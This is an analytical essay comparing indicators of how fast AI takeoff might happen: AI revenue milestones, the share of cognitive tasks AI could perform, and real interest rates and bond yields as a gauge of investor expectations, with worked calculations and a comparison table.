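Christiano proposed AI's yearly revenue as a test of takeoff speed that would give results long before GDP does. He considers a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars. On the fast view, growth becomes explosive while revenue is still lower, but it is unclear how much lower. In 2023, Christiano suggested spreading the fast view's probability evenly over the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion.

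Every step that revenue passes without an explosion is then evidence against a fast takeoff. At $1 billion, which Christiano guessed AI would earn in 2023, revenue has passed two of the six steps. Getting that far without an explosion had a two-thirds chance under the fast view and was certain under the slow view, so the odds shift by a factor of 1.5 towards a slow takeoff. At $100 billion, the total shift is a factor of 3. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance of a slow takeoff at 75%.

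Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Starting from Christiano's $1 billion, those rates give about $15 billion in 2025 and, if the early 2026 pace lasts all year, $120 billion in 2026. Revenue would then reach $10 trillion in a little over two years at eightfold annual growth, or in almost four years at the 2024 rate.

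Part of the acceleration may come from adding companies' revenues together. Todd notes that OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has $80 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has $20 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

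A critic rejected the test, arguing that the fast view implies nothing about what weaker AI earns, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. The critic also thought $1 billion was never in doubt, since translation alone is a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must still believe weaker AI won't transform the economy first, so they should be able to say where its revenue will stop growing.

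Christiano's reply is convincing for revenue in the trillions, but the critic is right about the early milestones. Passing $1 billion was poor evidence because nearly everyone expected it. Revenue can also mislead because it depends on whether work happens inside one firm or between two, and because competition can push prices far below what AI is worth to its users. Christiano suggested that spending on AI might be a more robust measure.

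### The share of cognitive work AI could do

Davidson's estimate of about three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them comes from a 2023 model based on effective compute, the computing power used in training after adjusting for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The length of the takeoff, measured this way, is then

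years = ln 10,000 / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Fivefold yearly growth gives 5.7 years, and hundredfold growth gives two. Davidson considered growth above fivefold likely and hundredfold possible, partly because AI would already be doing some of the research.

This measure separates what AI can do from what people use it for. Davidson expected a longer gap, about ten years, between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95%, if people keep it under control. He expected regulation, caution and resistance from workers and firms to slow adoption.

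The starting point is hard to identify. The 20% figure Acemoglu used comes from a study of tasks that AI could speed up, which is a much lower standard than doing them alone. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did 1.4% of work with AI in mid-2026, but this measures use, and AI could already be capable of much more. Tasks within a job also depend on one another, so a firm may get little from AI that can do a fifth of an accountant's tasks until it reorganises the rest. People could disagree for years about whether AI "could readily" do that fifth.

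### Interest rates as a forecast

All these measures describe AI now or in the recent past. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors expect, first published in 2023 and developed in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make them lend less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. A standard approximation is

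real rate = impatience + yearly risk of catastrophe + growth of consumption / *σ*

The last term depends on *σ*, which measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With impatience at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20%, if people are certain of it, gives 21%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about 10 percentage points to the real rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

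Interest rates respond much less to a possible explosion in wealth or catastrophe than to an expected one. Suppose a bond's repayment would be worth almost nothing to its owner after either event. A 20% chance that one of them happens then lowers the bond's price by about 20%. On a long-term bond, that loss is spread over many years, so the annual interest rate rises by much less.

| Chance of explosion or catastrophe before repayment | Extra yearly yield, 10-year bond | Extra yearly yield, 30-year bond |
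|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% during 2025. If AI were the only cause, that one-point rise would correspond to a 26% chance of explosion or catastrophe within 30 years. But central bank policy and heavy government borrowing also raise rates, and so does borrowing to build data centres, even if no lender expects explosive growth. Rates therefore suggest that investors are not nearly certain of a takeoff, but they are too imprecise a measure to distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% one.

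In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. But there were few releases to study, and a good model can disappoint investors who expected a better one.

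The theory may also be wrong about the direction for many savers. If AI replaces workers and its profits go to the owners of capital, someone who expects to lose their job should save more, which pushes rates down. Traders who expect a catastrophe can profit from betting against bonds only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. They could instead borrow and spend now, but few people can borrow much at close to the government's rate. If investors don't see a sudden takeoff coming, rates won't move.

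### How fast and how much

The measures would move at different times, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | In a sudden takeoff | In a gradual takeoff | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and capability indices | Rise beforehand, but the steepest part may happen in unreleased models | Rise years before GDP | How fast AI improves |
| Research speed inside companies | Rises months beforehand, perhaps the only clear sign | Rises years before GDP | How fast, and whether the pace is increasing |
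| Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | Goes from 20% to 100% within months, too quickly for surveys | Takes several years | How fast AI becomes able to replace people |
| AI revenue | May still be small, or stall if companies keep their best models | Reaches trillions of dollars before growth is explosive | How much people pay for AI |
| Real interest rates | Stay normal unless investors see it coming | Rise some years before growth | How much change investors expect |

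Measures of speed show changes earlier than measures of economic impact, but companies control most of the data, and the tests mostly cover work that a computer can check. Revenue and interest rates are public and hard to fake, but they depend on adoption and investors' beliefs. Converting between speed and impact requires knowing how much work AI does in ordinary firms without a person's help. OpenAI now estimates this for its own research tasks, but few firms outside the AI industry publish anything comparable.
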